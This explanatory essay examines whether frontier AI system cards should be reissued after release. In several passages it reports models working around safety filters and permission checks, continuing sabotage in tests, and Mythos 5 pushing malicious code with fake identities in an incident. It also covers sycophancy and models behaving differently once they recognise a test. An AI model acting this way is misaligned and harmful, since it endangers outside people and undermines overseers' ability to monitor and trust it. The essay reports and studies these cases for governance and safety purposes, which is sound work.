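# Should frontier model safety documentation be periodically reissued after deployment?

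## What does a system card say, and about which system?

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes a model's tested capabilities, its risks and its safeguards. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, usually publish one on the day they release a model. Some call it a model card. Outside researchers, business customers and governments use it to learn what the developer checked before releasing the system.

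The model then stays in use for months or years. During that time the developer may change the model, the software around it or the safeguards, and people find new uses for it. Whether and when developers should reissue the card as this happens is an open question in AI governance.

### Origins of the form

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the first cards, a record of one to two pages to accompany every released machine learning model. The proposal responded to a run of failures that came to light only after release. Commercial face recognition systems, for instance, made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, and the documentation gave buyers little warning. The proposed card had nine sections, including intended use, test results and caveats, and the worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments.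 The card already allowed for models changing. It included a field for the version covered and how it differed from earlier versions, so that readers could match known bugs to the right one.

Unlike a smile detector, a large language model does many jobs, and companies sell it inside products with their own filters and interfaces. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea that risk arises in the whole system, not just in the model. Meta later published 22 system cards on subjects such as how Facebook and Instagram rank posts.

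OpenAI first used the name "system card" for a frontier model in March 2023, when it published a card of about 60 pages for GPT-4. It compared an early version of the model with the launch version and reported that its mitigations had made the launch version significantly safer. OpenAI also warned that the card was "not comprehensive, and we expect to learn more over time", more or less conceding that a card goes out of date.

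System cards published in 2026 vary widely in length. Anthropic's card for its June model, Claude Fable 5, has 319 pages, while xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has eight, including references. The terms "system card" and "model card" also overlap, and xAI uses both for its Grok 4.20 document. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines system cards as descriptions of "the properties and risk profile of AI systems" and adds that many companies' "model cards" cover much the same ground.

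### What a current card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a long example, at about 210 pages. Both names refer to the same model, with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted users and has looser safeguards.

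About 40 pages cover ordinary capabilities such as coding, mathematics and office work. Other chapters cover dangerous capabilities: whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, break into computer systems, or automate AI research. For the weapons question, Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and to rate that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4, the score for insights that few people in the world could provide.

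The longest chapter, at nearly 50 pages, covers the model's behaviour. Anthropic looked for deception, cheating on tasks and evasion of oversight through automated audits and by monitoring its staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or started helper agents with permission checks switched off. Other chapters cover responses to harmful requests, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files, and the model's possible welfare.

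The safeguards include access controls and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen exchanges and block dangerous ones. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 might significantly help a person with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, but that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It therefore released the model with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

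Not every developer reports this much. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared the documents of eight developers in late 2025. It found tests of automated AI research only in those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and no mention of cybersecurity tests in those of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the safety sections for open-weight models, which anyone can download, often consist of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested the model.

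### Who reads it

Mitchell and colleagues imagined a wide readership, from software developers and policymakers to people seeking a remedy after a model had harmed them. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, have corporate buyers in mind. A buyer can read a card to learn which uses the developer prohibits, how reliable the system is on the topics that matter to the business, and where a person should check its output.

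Independent writers also read the long cards closely, and sometimes find things that few customers would. The day after Fable 5 came out, Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) drew attention to a passage that another reader, Jonathon Ready, had found in the card. In that passage, Anthropic disclosed that it limited the model's effectiveness when people asked for help with building frontier language models. Anthropic amended the card the next day, June 11, when the card was two days old. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists mostly small corrections, but also a new description of that safeguard, which Anthropic had changed so that it handed such requests to a different model.

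### The chain of claims

In a system card, the developer claims roughly that a specific model snapshot, with a specific scaffold and safeguards, was acceptable for its expected use, based on tests run with specific methods on specific dates. If any of these conditions changes, the test results may still hold, but the card alone no longer shows that they do.

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. Anthropic tested the final snapshots of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 unless it stated otherwise. The exceptions include several weapons-related scores. These come from an earlier snapshot without refusal training, because a model that refuses harmful requests can look less capable than it is. This choice is sensible, but readers must trust that the earlier snapshot resembles the released one. xAI likewise gave outside evaluators an early snapshot of Grok 4.20 and reported its own results mainly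 from the final version. A product name, unlike a snapshot, may refer to different versions over time. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the scores for older models come from their latest versions, and OpenAI cautions that these scores may differ from those it published at launch.

The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together, and xAI ran some tests both ways. The error in the model's stated confidence was 0.19 with one agent and 0.26 with several. On other tests the two modes scored about the same. xAI reported weapons and hacking tests only for the single-agent mode, so customers who use the multi-agent mode have no published results for those dangers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the standing instructions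 the company uses on its own website. A business that builds on the model with different instructions can't assume the same improvement.

A deployed product can be safer than the system that was tested if the test leaves out some of the product's safeguards. OpenAI measured Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) without the classifiers it uses in production. The product is probably harder to misuse than those scores suggest, as long as the classifiers keep working as they did at launch.

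Testing methods also change, sometimes between one card and the next. Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run a set of virology questions, on which human experts average 0.221. Under the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, the same models scored 0.55 and 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and it is likely right, given that all four scores are far above the human average. But anyone who compares cards from different months has to know which version produced each score. Cards can also contain mistakes. OpenAI corrected the Astra card's scores on a health test 19 days after publishing the card, because it had configured the test wrongly.

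Someone then has to judge whether the results are acceptable, and the numbers alone are rarely enough to decide. Anthropic admits that it is hard to tell with full confidence whether the model passes the lower of its two weapons thresholds, and it applies the protections as if it does. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for the November successor, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel. He wants the company to specify which biology results would have crossed the next threshold, though he thinks most of its decisions turn out well and agrees with the biology decision in that card. His objection is relevant to reissuing cards because, without a stated threshold, an outsider who sees a new result can't tell whether it would have changed the decision.

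The last link is the expected use. xAI warns against using Grok 4.20 for autonomous decisions in medicine, law or finance without proper human oversight. A developer can also widen a model's use after release. On September 29, 26 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Running an always-on agent is a different use from answering questions in a chat window, even if the underlying model is the same.

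### Related documents

People easily confuse the system card with several related documents. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A risk report assesses the risk from all of a developer's relevant models as of a stated date, called the coverage date. An addendum adds to or amends an existing system card.

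| Document | Subject | Timing | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One model, its test results and its safeguards | At release | The public |
| Addendum | A changed or related model | After the original card, when the developer sees a need | The public |
| Risk report | All of a developer's relevant models together | Recurring, apart from any single release | The public, sometimes with redactions |
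| Safety framework | The developer's rules for testing and for responding to severe risks | Standing, with occasional revisions | The public and the developer's own staff |
| Model Report | The safety of one model, under the EU Code of Practice | When the model enters the EU market, with later updates | The EU AI Office |

Anthropic publishes system cards and risk reports on separate schedules, and in each card it explains how the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report. The September card thus builds on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, whose coverage date is July 15. Someone who reads only the card learns what changed but doesn't get the full argument behind the earlier assessment.

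Addenda can scatter information in a similar way. OpenAI first covered a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to the Astra card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page then listed both an October update for Luna and a related model, Sol, and a separate addendum for Luna dated October 29. A customer would have to read all three documents to learn what OpenAI had reported about Luna's safety.

### Leaving, amending or reissuing

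After release, a developer can leave a card unchanged, reissue it when a defined event or change occurs (a triggered update), or reissue it on a fixed schedule whether or not anyone knows of a change (a periodic update). The six entries in the Astra changelog were made because someone at OpenAI had noticed an error, wanted to clarify a passage or had something new to add. Such amendments depend on somebody noticing a need for them. A fixed schedule makes the developer check even when nobody has noticed anything, though some of the resulting reports will contain little.

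Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 on November 9. With releases this close together, new system cards appear often, but each covers a new model. Customers who stay on an older model learn little from these cards about how it has fared since its release.

For models that companies use only internally, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) compares a section in the ordinary system card with a separate periodic document. The section is less work for the developer, but the periodic document would keep appearing even if the developer stopped publishing cards for new models.

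Medicines are the closest established comparison, because regulators approve a drug based on trials in a limited number of people, and far more people then take it. Drug companies must therefore keep reviewing a drug's safety after approval and report to regulators at set intervals, whether or not a new problem has appeared.

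## What can make a system card wrong after release?

A system card can go out of date because the system or its use has changed, or because people have learned something new about a system that stayed the same. A developer usually knows when it has changed its own product, but months may pass before anyone finds a flaw that was present from the start.

### Changes to the model and the software around it

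Developers often keep training a model after release. They may also compress it to make it cheaper to run, for instance by storing its weights with less precision. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) separates these changes from changes to the rest of the system. The rest of the system includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message), the safety classifiers, the tools and documents the model can use, the routing that decides which model answers a request, and the amount of computation allowed for each answer. A developer can change all of these without changing the weights, so a customer can use the same snapshot as last month and get different behaviour.

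Anthropic made a routing change of this kind in June, when it decided to send some of Fable 5's requests to another model. Changes to classifiers can matter even more. If Anthropic weakened the extra safeguards that set Fable 5.1 apart from Mythos 5.1, much of the card's argument for a public release would fail, even though the model would be the same one Anthropic tested.

Product names make such changes harder to follow. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall trace how the company applied it to several versions of the underlying model. Google documents that the auto-updated name of a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version. A customer who built software using one of these names in 2024 may have been switched to newer models without choosing to be, and how much the customer hears about each switch depends on the provider.

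Outsiders have tried to measure this kind of drift since 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 seemed to have lost most of its ability to recognise prime numbers. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor then pointed out that the test contained only primes. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version that it wasn't, so neither could really tell whether a number was prime. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but the experiment gave no evidence that it had lost an ability. A change in behaviour can be serious by itself for someone who relies on a system card, since many of the card's safety results concern the model's behaviour rather than its ability.

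### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans.

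OpenAI makes such updates partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and how recent its data was. Each change looked like an improvement on its own. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early assessment that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up signal probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's simpler first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

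OpenAI ran its usual checks before the launch. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, whereas this update was a danger to people who used ChatGPT in good faith. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the company had to weigh their impressions against the favourable measurements. It launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

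OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It monitored early usage and user feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within about six days, users got the old model, the new one, the new one with a changed system prompt, and then the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o.

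No fixed schedule for reissuing system cards would have been fast enough for this update. Requiring a new card for every update might not have helped either, because OpenAI would have reported the same tests, and the results looked fine. OpenAI describes its safety testing in system cards for big new launches, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle. It has since decided to include sycophancy tests in its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

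### Better scaffolds and more computing

Even if a developer doesn't change its system, other people can improve the model's performance. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for doing this, including better prompts, tools and scaffolds. They estimated that most of these techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, usually for a small fraction of the cost of training.

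The choice of scaffold can still have a large effect on recent models' scores. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involved reproducing the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. With the same reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the tasks in a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 94.9% in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI. CORE-Agent worked well for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which solved all 39 tasks in it. In a third scaffold, OpenCode, Opus 4.6 solved 82.1% and GPT-5.4 did about as well. A developer that tested for dangerous capabilities in the wrong scaffold could conclude that a model was about half as capable as it really is.

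Models often do best in their maker's own agent software, or scaffold. On ten scenarios in *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus gained 20.5% when it ran in Anthropic's scaffold instead of the benchmark's own, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open model, lost 12.8% in OpenAI's. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well agents train other language models, a task closer to what system cards cover. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.3% in Google's scaffold and 14.9% in OpenCode, though the OpenCode score comes from a single run.

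Evidence is mixed on whether this gap shrinks as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, compares scaffolds on software tasks and reports scores between 33.6% and 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only between 73.2% and 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found the opposite on GAIA, a set of questions that require tool use and multi-step reasoning. The scaffold alone changed a model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will avoid the problem.

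Many of these comparisons are small, so chance can produce differences that look like scaffold effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks from 0.667 to 0.400. But repeating one Claude Sonnet 4.6 run with no changes moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867. Chance could explain a difference of a few points, but it can't plausibly explain GPT-5.4's jump from 51.3% to 94.9%, since the 95% ranges around the two figures are far apart.

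The choice of test also affects how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures this similarity on a scale where higher means more alike. It was 0.85 on a version of the paper-reproduction tasks and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing test, with wide uncertainty around both figures. A system card's ranking of a new model as no more dangerous than its predecessor could be right in one scaffold and wrong in another.

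The evidence on computing budgets is thinner. In Codex CLI, Nadgir and colleagues also varied how much reasoning GPT-5.4 did before it answered. It solved 36 of the 39 tasks at the lowest of four settings and 38 at the two highest. On 19 similar tasks from other fields, it went from 16 to all 19. These gains are within the margin of error, and the model had little room to improve because it started close to a perfect score. Extra computing could make a bigger difference on harder tasks. According to the survey of scaffolds, companies' own scores for their models exceed the best open-source results by 2 to 4%. The survey attributes this to better prompts, more computing and selecting the best of several candidate answers, rather than to better models.

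### New uses and new attacks

People also find uses that the developer didn't expect, or didn't expect to become so common. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year before. This made flattery more dangerous, because validating the fears of someone in a mental health crisis may do much more harm than praising a bad business plan. A card written for the earlier mix of users could have described the model accurately and still missed where most of the harm would arise.

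*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for frontier systems, because their abilities depend on context, prompts, tools and the products around them. It adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. If a card omits a use, readers often can't tell whether the developer considered it and found it harmless or never thought of it.

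New jailbreaks can also make a system card misleading. The jailbreak resistance a developer reports covers the attacks its testers tried before release. Outsiders can keep looking for others for as long as the model is available, and they can study the actual product and share what works. Once someone publishes a new jailbreak, the old score is still an accurate record of the test, but it makes the product look safer than it is. If the developer responds with a new classifier, the product may become safer than it was at release, and the card is out of date in that case too.

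### What clean tests can't rule out

A system card can turn out to be wrong even if the system, its users and its attackers all stay the same, because developers test a model thousands of times and customers may use it billions of times.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses. The probability that it passes n tests without failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures want to know how large p could plausibly be, and they usually choose the value at which the chance of seeing no failures is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

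If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0003, so the tests can't rule out 300 failures per million uses, or 3,000 a day for a product that handles ten million requests a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but lowering the bound to one failure per million uses would take about three million clean tests. A failure that happens once in every 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 tests.

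The rule also understates the risk, because it assumes the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a developer runs 100 scenarios 100 times each, results from the same scenario will probably be strongly correlated. In the worst case, the 10,000 tests provide little more information than 100 would, and the bound rises to 3%.

Real use may also differ from the tests because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal workings during its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the Mythos 5.2 card, reports that awareness of the test appeared to shape something the model chose to do in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects, fairly, that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which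 direction. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind will make the statistical bound smaller without making the conclusion more reliable.

A different kind of test can reveal failures that an earlier one couldn't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested whether three Anthropic models, the latest a preview of Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research, and found no instances of it. AISI warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. In a later round with newer models, it also checked whether a model would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because the models were different, but they make the earlier finding of no sabotage less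 reassuring.

Sometimes a system card is wrong because a test it relied on was flawed. When agents became good enough to solve nearly all of the original paper-reproduction benchmark, Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs. They found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 tasks that an agent could solve through a shortcut. Weaker agents hadn't got far enough to expose these problems. Anyone who had published a score on the benchmark now had reason to doubt it, even though the model hadn't changed.

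### Incidents that come to light later

Evidence can also go unnoticed in a developer's own records for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August it realised that the search had missed some transcripts, and it found a fourth incident among them. That incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had happened in January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

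An outside organisation, AISI, found a more serious case on July 28, 2026, when it discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. The agents' task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it tested seven models in 122 runs and identified 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had introduced in June together with Fable 5, was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

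AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules, but the model broke the rules in other runs too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. That is about one in five, but the test conditions were too unusual to treat this as the rate in ordinary use.

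AISI attributes the behaviour to the hard task, the open internet connection and the model's persistence, not to any change in the model since its release. The tendency was presumably there in June and emerged under these conditions. This suggests that the incident revealed something new about the model, although one could argue that it was a case of changed use. AISI's assumptions were also out of date. It had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

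Anthropic and AISI each published an assessment on October 23. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet access. The model resumed its work from a written summary of what it had done so far, which the researchers edited to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately about the maintainer, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

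A model can therefore do well on a test that only asks for its judgement, yet act against that judgement during a long task. Mythos 5 was one of six models, out of seven compared, that frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The six also included Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so one investigation added to what readers should know about several models from two companies. AISI published the result seven weeks after the date of Mythos 5.1's system card.

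The investigation also found that Mythos 5 often concluded its targets were simulated, for reasons the researchers judged clearly invalid. A monitoring program that reads the model's reasoning may accept those reasons. Anthropic had already found, when it analysed an earlier incident, that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason. Readers of a card that lists monitoring as a safeguard would want to know about this weakness.

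Newer models did better in both assessments. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they had recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks by Opus 5.5 in the recreated incident, but they also saw more signs that it suspected an evaluation. They left GPT-6 Astra out of that part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often to trust the results. Both explanations may be partly right, and the published evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. Until someone can separate them, a better score in a newer card is weaker evidence of better behaviour than it appears to be.

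### Which claims expire first

Claims about the product as customers receive it become outdated fastest. OpenAI took two days to replace GPT-4o and one night to replace the model's instructions. A description of which classifiers are running, or of how a chatbot responds to someone in distress, may stay accurate only until the next update, unless the card specifies a snapshot and settings that customers can keep using.

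A claim that a model can't do something dangerous can also become false, even if the developer never changes the model. It holds only until someone builds a better scaffold or finds a new way around the safeguards, and nobody can predict when that will happen. But once testers have shown that a snapshot can do something, no later discovery takes that ability away. As a card ages, it is therefore more likely to understate what the model can do than to overstate it.

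A developer's report that it never saw a certain behaviour usually remains true, but a single incident may be enough to overturn the conclusion that the model won't behave that way. The number of tests, and how closely they resembled real use, already limited the support for that conclusion when the card came out.

Plain records of test results stay accurate longest. If a card states that a specific model snapshot, run in a specific scaffold, got a certain score on a specific version of a test, that statement remains correct unless someone finds an error in the test. For example, GPT-5.4's score of 51.3% in the CORE-Agent scaffold is still correct for that combination, but it doesn't show the limit of what GPT-5.4 can do.

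## Do developers say so when a deployed model changes?

Test results for one snapshot of a model are useful to customers only if they know which snapshot they are using. Developers reliably announce new models but are much less consistent about announcing changes to a model that keeps its name. Outsiders have almost no way to check what a company is running.

### OpenAI's October 2025 addendum

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. Twenty-four days later, it published *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the updated model with the August 15 version. OpenAI reported that the update reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80%.

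OpenAI created two tests for this launch and also ran them on the August version, which came out before the tests existed. One covers conversations in which the user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. A language model grades the answers, and a higher score means that fewer of them break OpenAI's policies. From the August version to the October version, the score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on the mental health test and from 0.507 to 0.976 on the emotional reliance test.

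The addendum also showed that the August version, ChatGPT's default model for seven weeks, failed nearly three quarters of a test about people in crisis. In the original card, OpenAI had said only that it was working on better benchmarks in this area. It had already replaced the August version when it published these scores.

The scores exaggerate the problem. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Choosing cases this way also exaggerates the new version's improvement, since almost any different model would do better on questions chosen because the old one failed them.

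The 65 to 80% figure doesn't follow from these scores either. Failures fell by about 90% on the mental health test (from 72.7% to 7.4%), by about 95% on emotional reliance, and by a little less than half on two older tests about self-harm. OpenAI refers readers to a blog post for more about the work, but nobody could reconstruct its main claim from the addendum alone.

OpenAI also repeated some of its ordinary tests, which helps catch side effects. Most scores improved, but the score for extremism slipped from 0.933 to 0.925, and the rate of made-up answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 0.49 to 0.52. The addendum has no new results on dangerous capabilities such as biology or hacking. That is reasonable for an update about tone and emotional support, but readers have to assume those capabilities stayed the same.

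### OpenAI's updates in 2026

OpenAI has since become faster at disclosing changes. It published *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) on August 6, the day it began giving ChatGPT users new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work stayed on the earlier versions. Each name then referred to two versions, which OpenAI distinguished in the document by month, July or August.

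OpenAI disclosed in that document that the August version of Sol did significantly worse in simulated conversations about self-harm than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it was replacing. OpenAI hadn't seen the same problem in experiments with real users, so it released the update and promised to investigate the difference. The comparison with GPT-5.5 Instant makes sense for a ChatGPT user who is about to be switched from one model to the other, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how the July and August versions of Sol differ.

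OpenAI published the next update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), two months later, on October 7. It covers harmful requests, users under 18, jailbreaks, mental health, factual errors and whether the models obey restrictions. 量子位, a Chinese technology outlet, goes through the 24-page document in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) and points out a large drop on a test of whether the model avoids making teenagers emotionally dependent on it. GPT-5.6 Luna had scored 0.927, and GPT-6 Luna, the new model for free users, scored 0.734. Scores for self-harm, gore and sexual content also fell.

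In other tests, both GPT-6 models resisted persistent jailbreak attempts better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. They did slightly worse than the September versions of GPT-6, but that difference could be chance. When a restriction blocked their task, GPT-6 Sol worked around it in 28% of cases and GPT-6 Luna in 15.9%, both less often than GPT-5.6. 量子位 also reports OpenAI's warning that the models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI again left the models in Codex and Work unchanged.

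A document's title doesn't always show whether an existing model has changed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from October 26, is about a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published four days later, covers a specialist model for the life sciences. A customer who uses Astra has to open a new addendum to its card to find out whether it concerns Astra.

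Smaller changes may appear only in release notes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, in ChatGPT and in the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. The entry describes answers that are easier to read and more natural, with fewer bullet points. Customers may not need to know more than that, but OpenAI had also expected the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic to be fairly subtle.

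OpenAI also revises cards when its understanding changes. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it expanded the card's discussion of limitations to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers. The card's changelog records both edits. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a changelog too.

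### Retesting a model that hasn't changed

Rerunning an old test on an unchanged model works as a control. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, either the test or something in the service around the model has changed, possibly without the developer knowing.

OpenAI's updates contain no clear example of the company reporting a change to a deployed model. The closest is from September 22, 19 days after Astra's release, when OpenAI ran revised versions of some of its alignment tests on the model and put the results in an appendix. These tests check whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions. The results were useful new evidence about a model already in use, but they came from revised tests, and the changelog doesn't mention whether Astra itself had changed since its release.

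Developers retest older models when they need a baseline for a newer one, which is how Anthropic came to have two sets of virology scores for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's baselines are harder to use as a control because its older models, policies, graders and questions may all have changed since launch. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across system cards.

Developers also tend to stop retesting a model once it drops out of the newest card's comparison tables. The model may still have many users, but new releases will no longer prompt retesting.

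### How nine providers compare

To see how common good disclosure is, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. Their scorecard has 29 questions on subjects including version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, and whether safety results can be traced to a version. They also scored seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models for customers.

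The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. All nine use dated or otherwise versioned model names, and eight keep a changelog or release notes, but only two flag which changes are relevant to safety. The companies document launches and prices in detail, but they document changes to an existing model's behaviour much less consistently. Chatbot users get the least information. None of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is using.

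The table shows results for six of the nine. The third column counts the seven questions about tracing safety results to a version.

| Developer | Total (of 37) | Tracing safety results (of 7) | How it documents versions and changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 4 | Addenda, dated updates and corrected cards |
| Anthropic | 20 | 5 | A card for each new version, with a fixed identifier |
| Google | 18 | 4 | Cards that compare a new model with the last one |
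| xAI | 15 | 4 | New cards, one of which corrected an earlier error |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 0 | Dated release notes |
| Meta | 8 | 4 | A Llama 4 card with comparisons to Llama 3.3 |

DeepSeek and Meta have nearly opposite gaps. DeepSeek's release notes record ten releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months, so a careful customer can work out which model was behind the name on a given date. But DeepSeek got no points on questions about tracing safety results, so the customer can't tell how each switch affected safety. Meta got half of its points from those questions, having published results on hacking, weapons and child safety for Llama 4 and compared them with Llama 3.3. Its total is low partly because it kept its hosted service behind a waitlist for part of the study.

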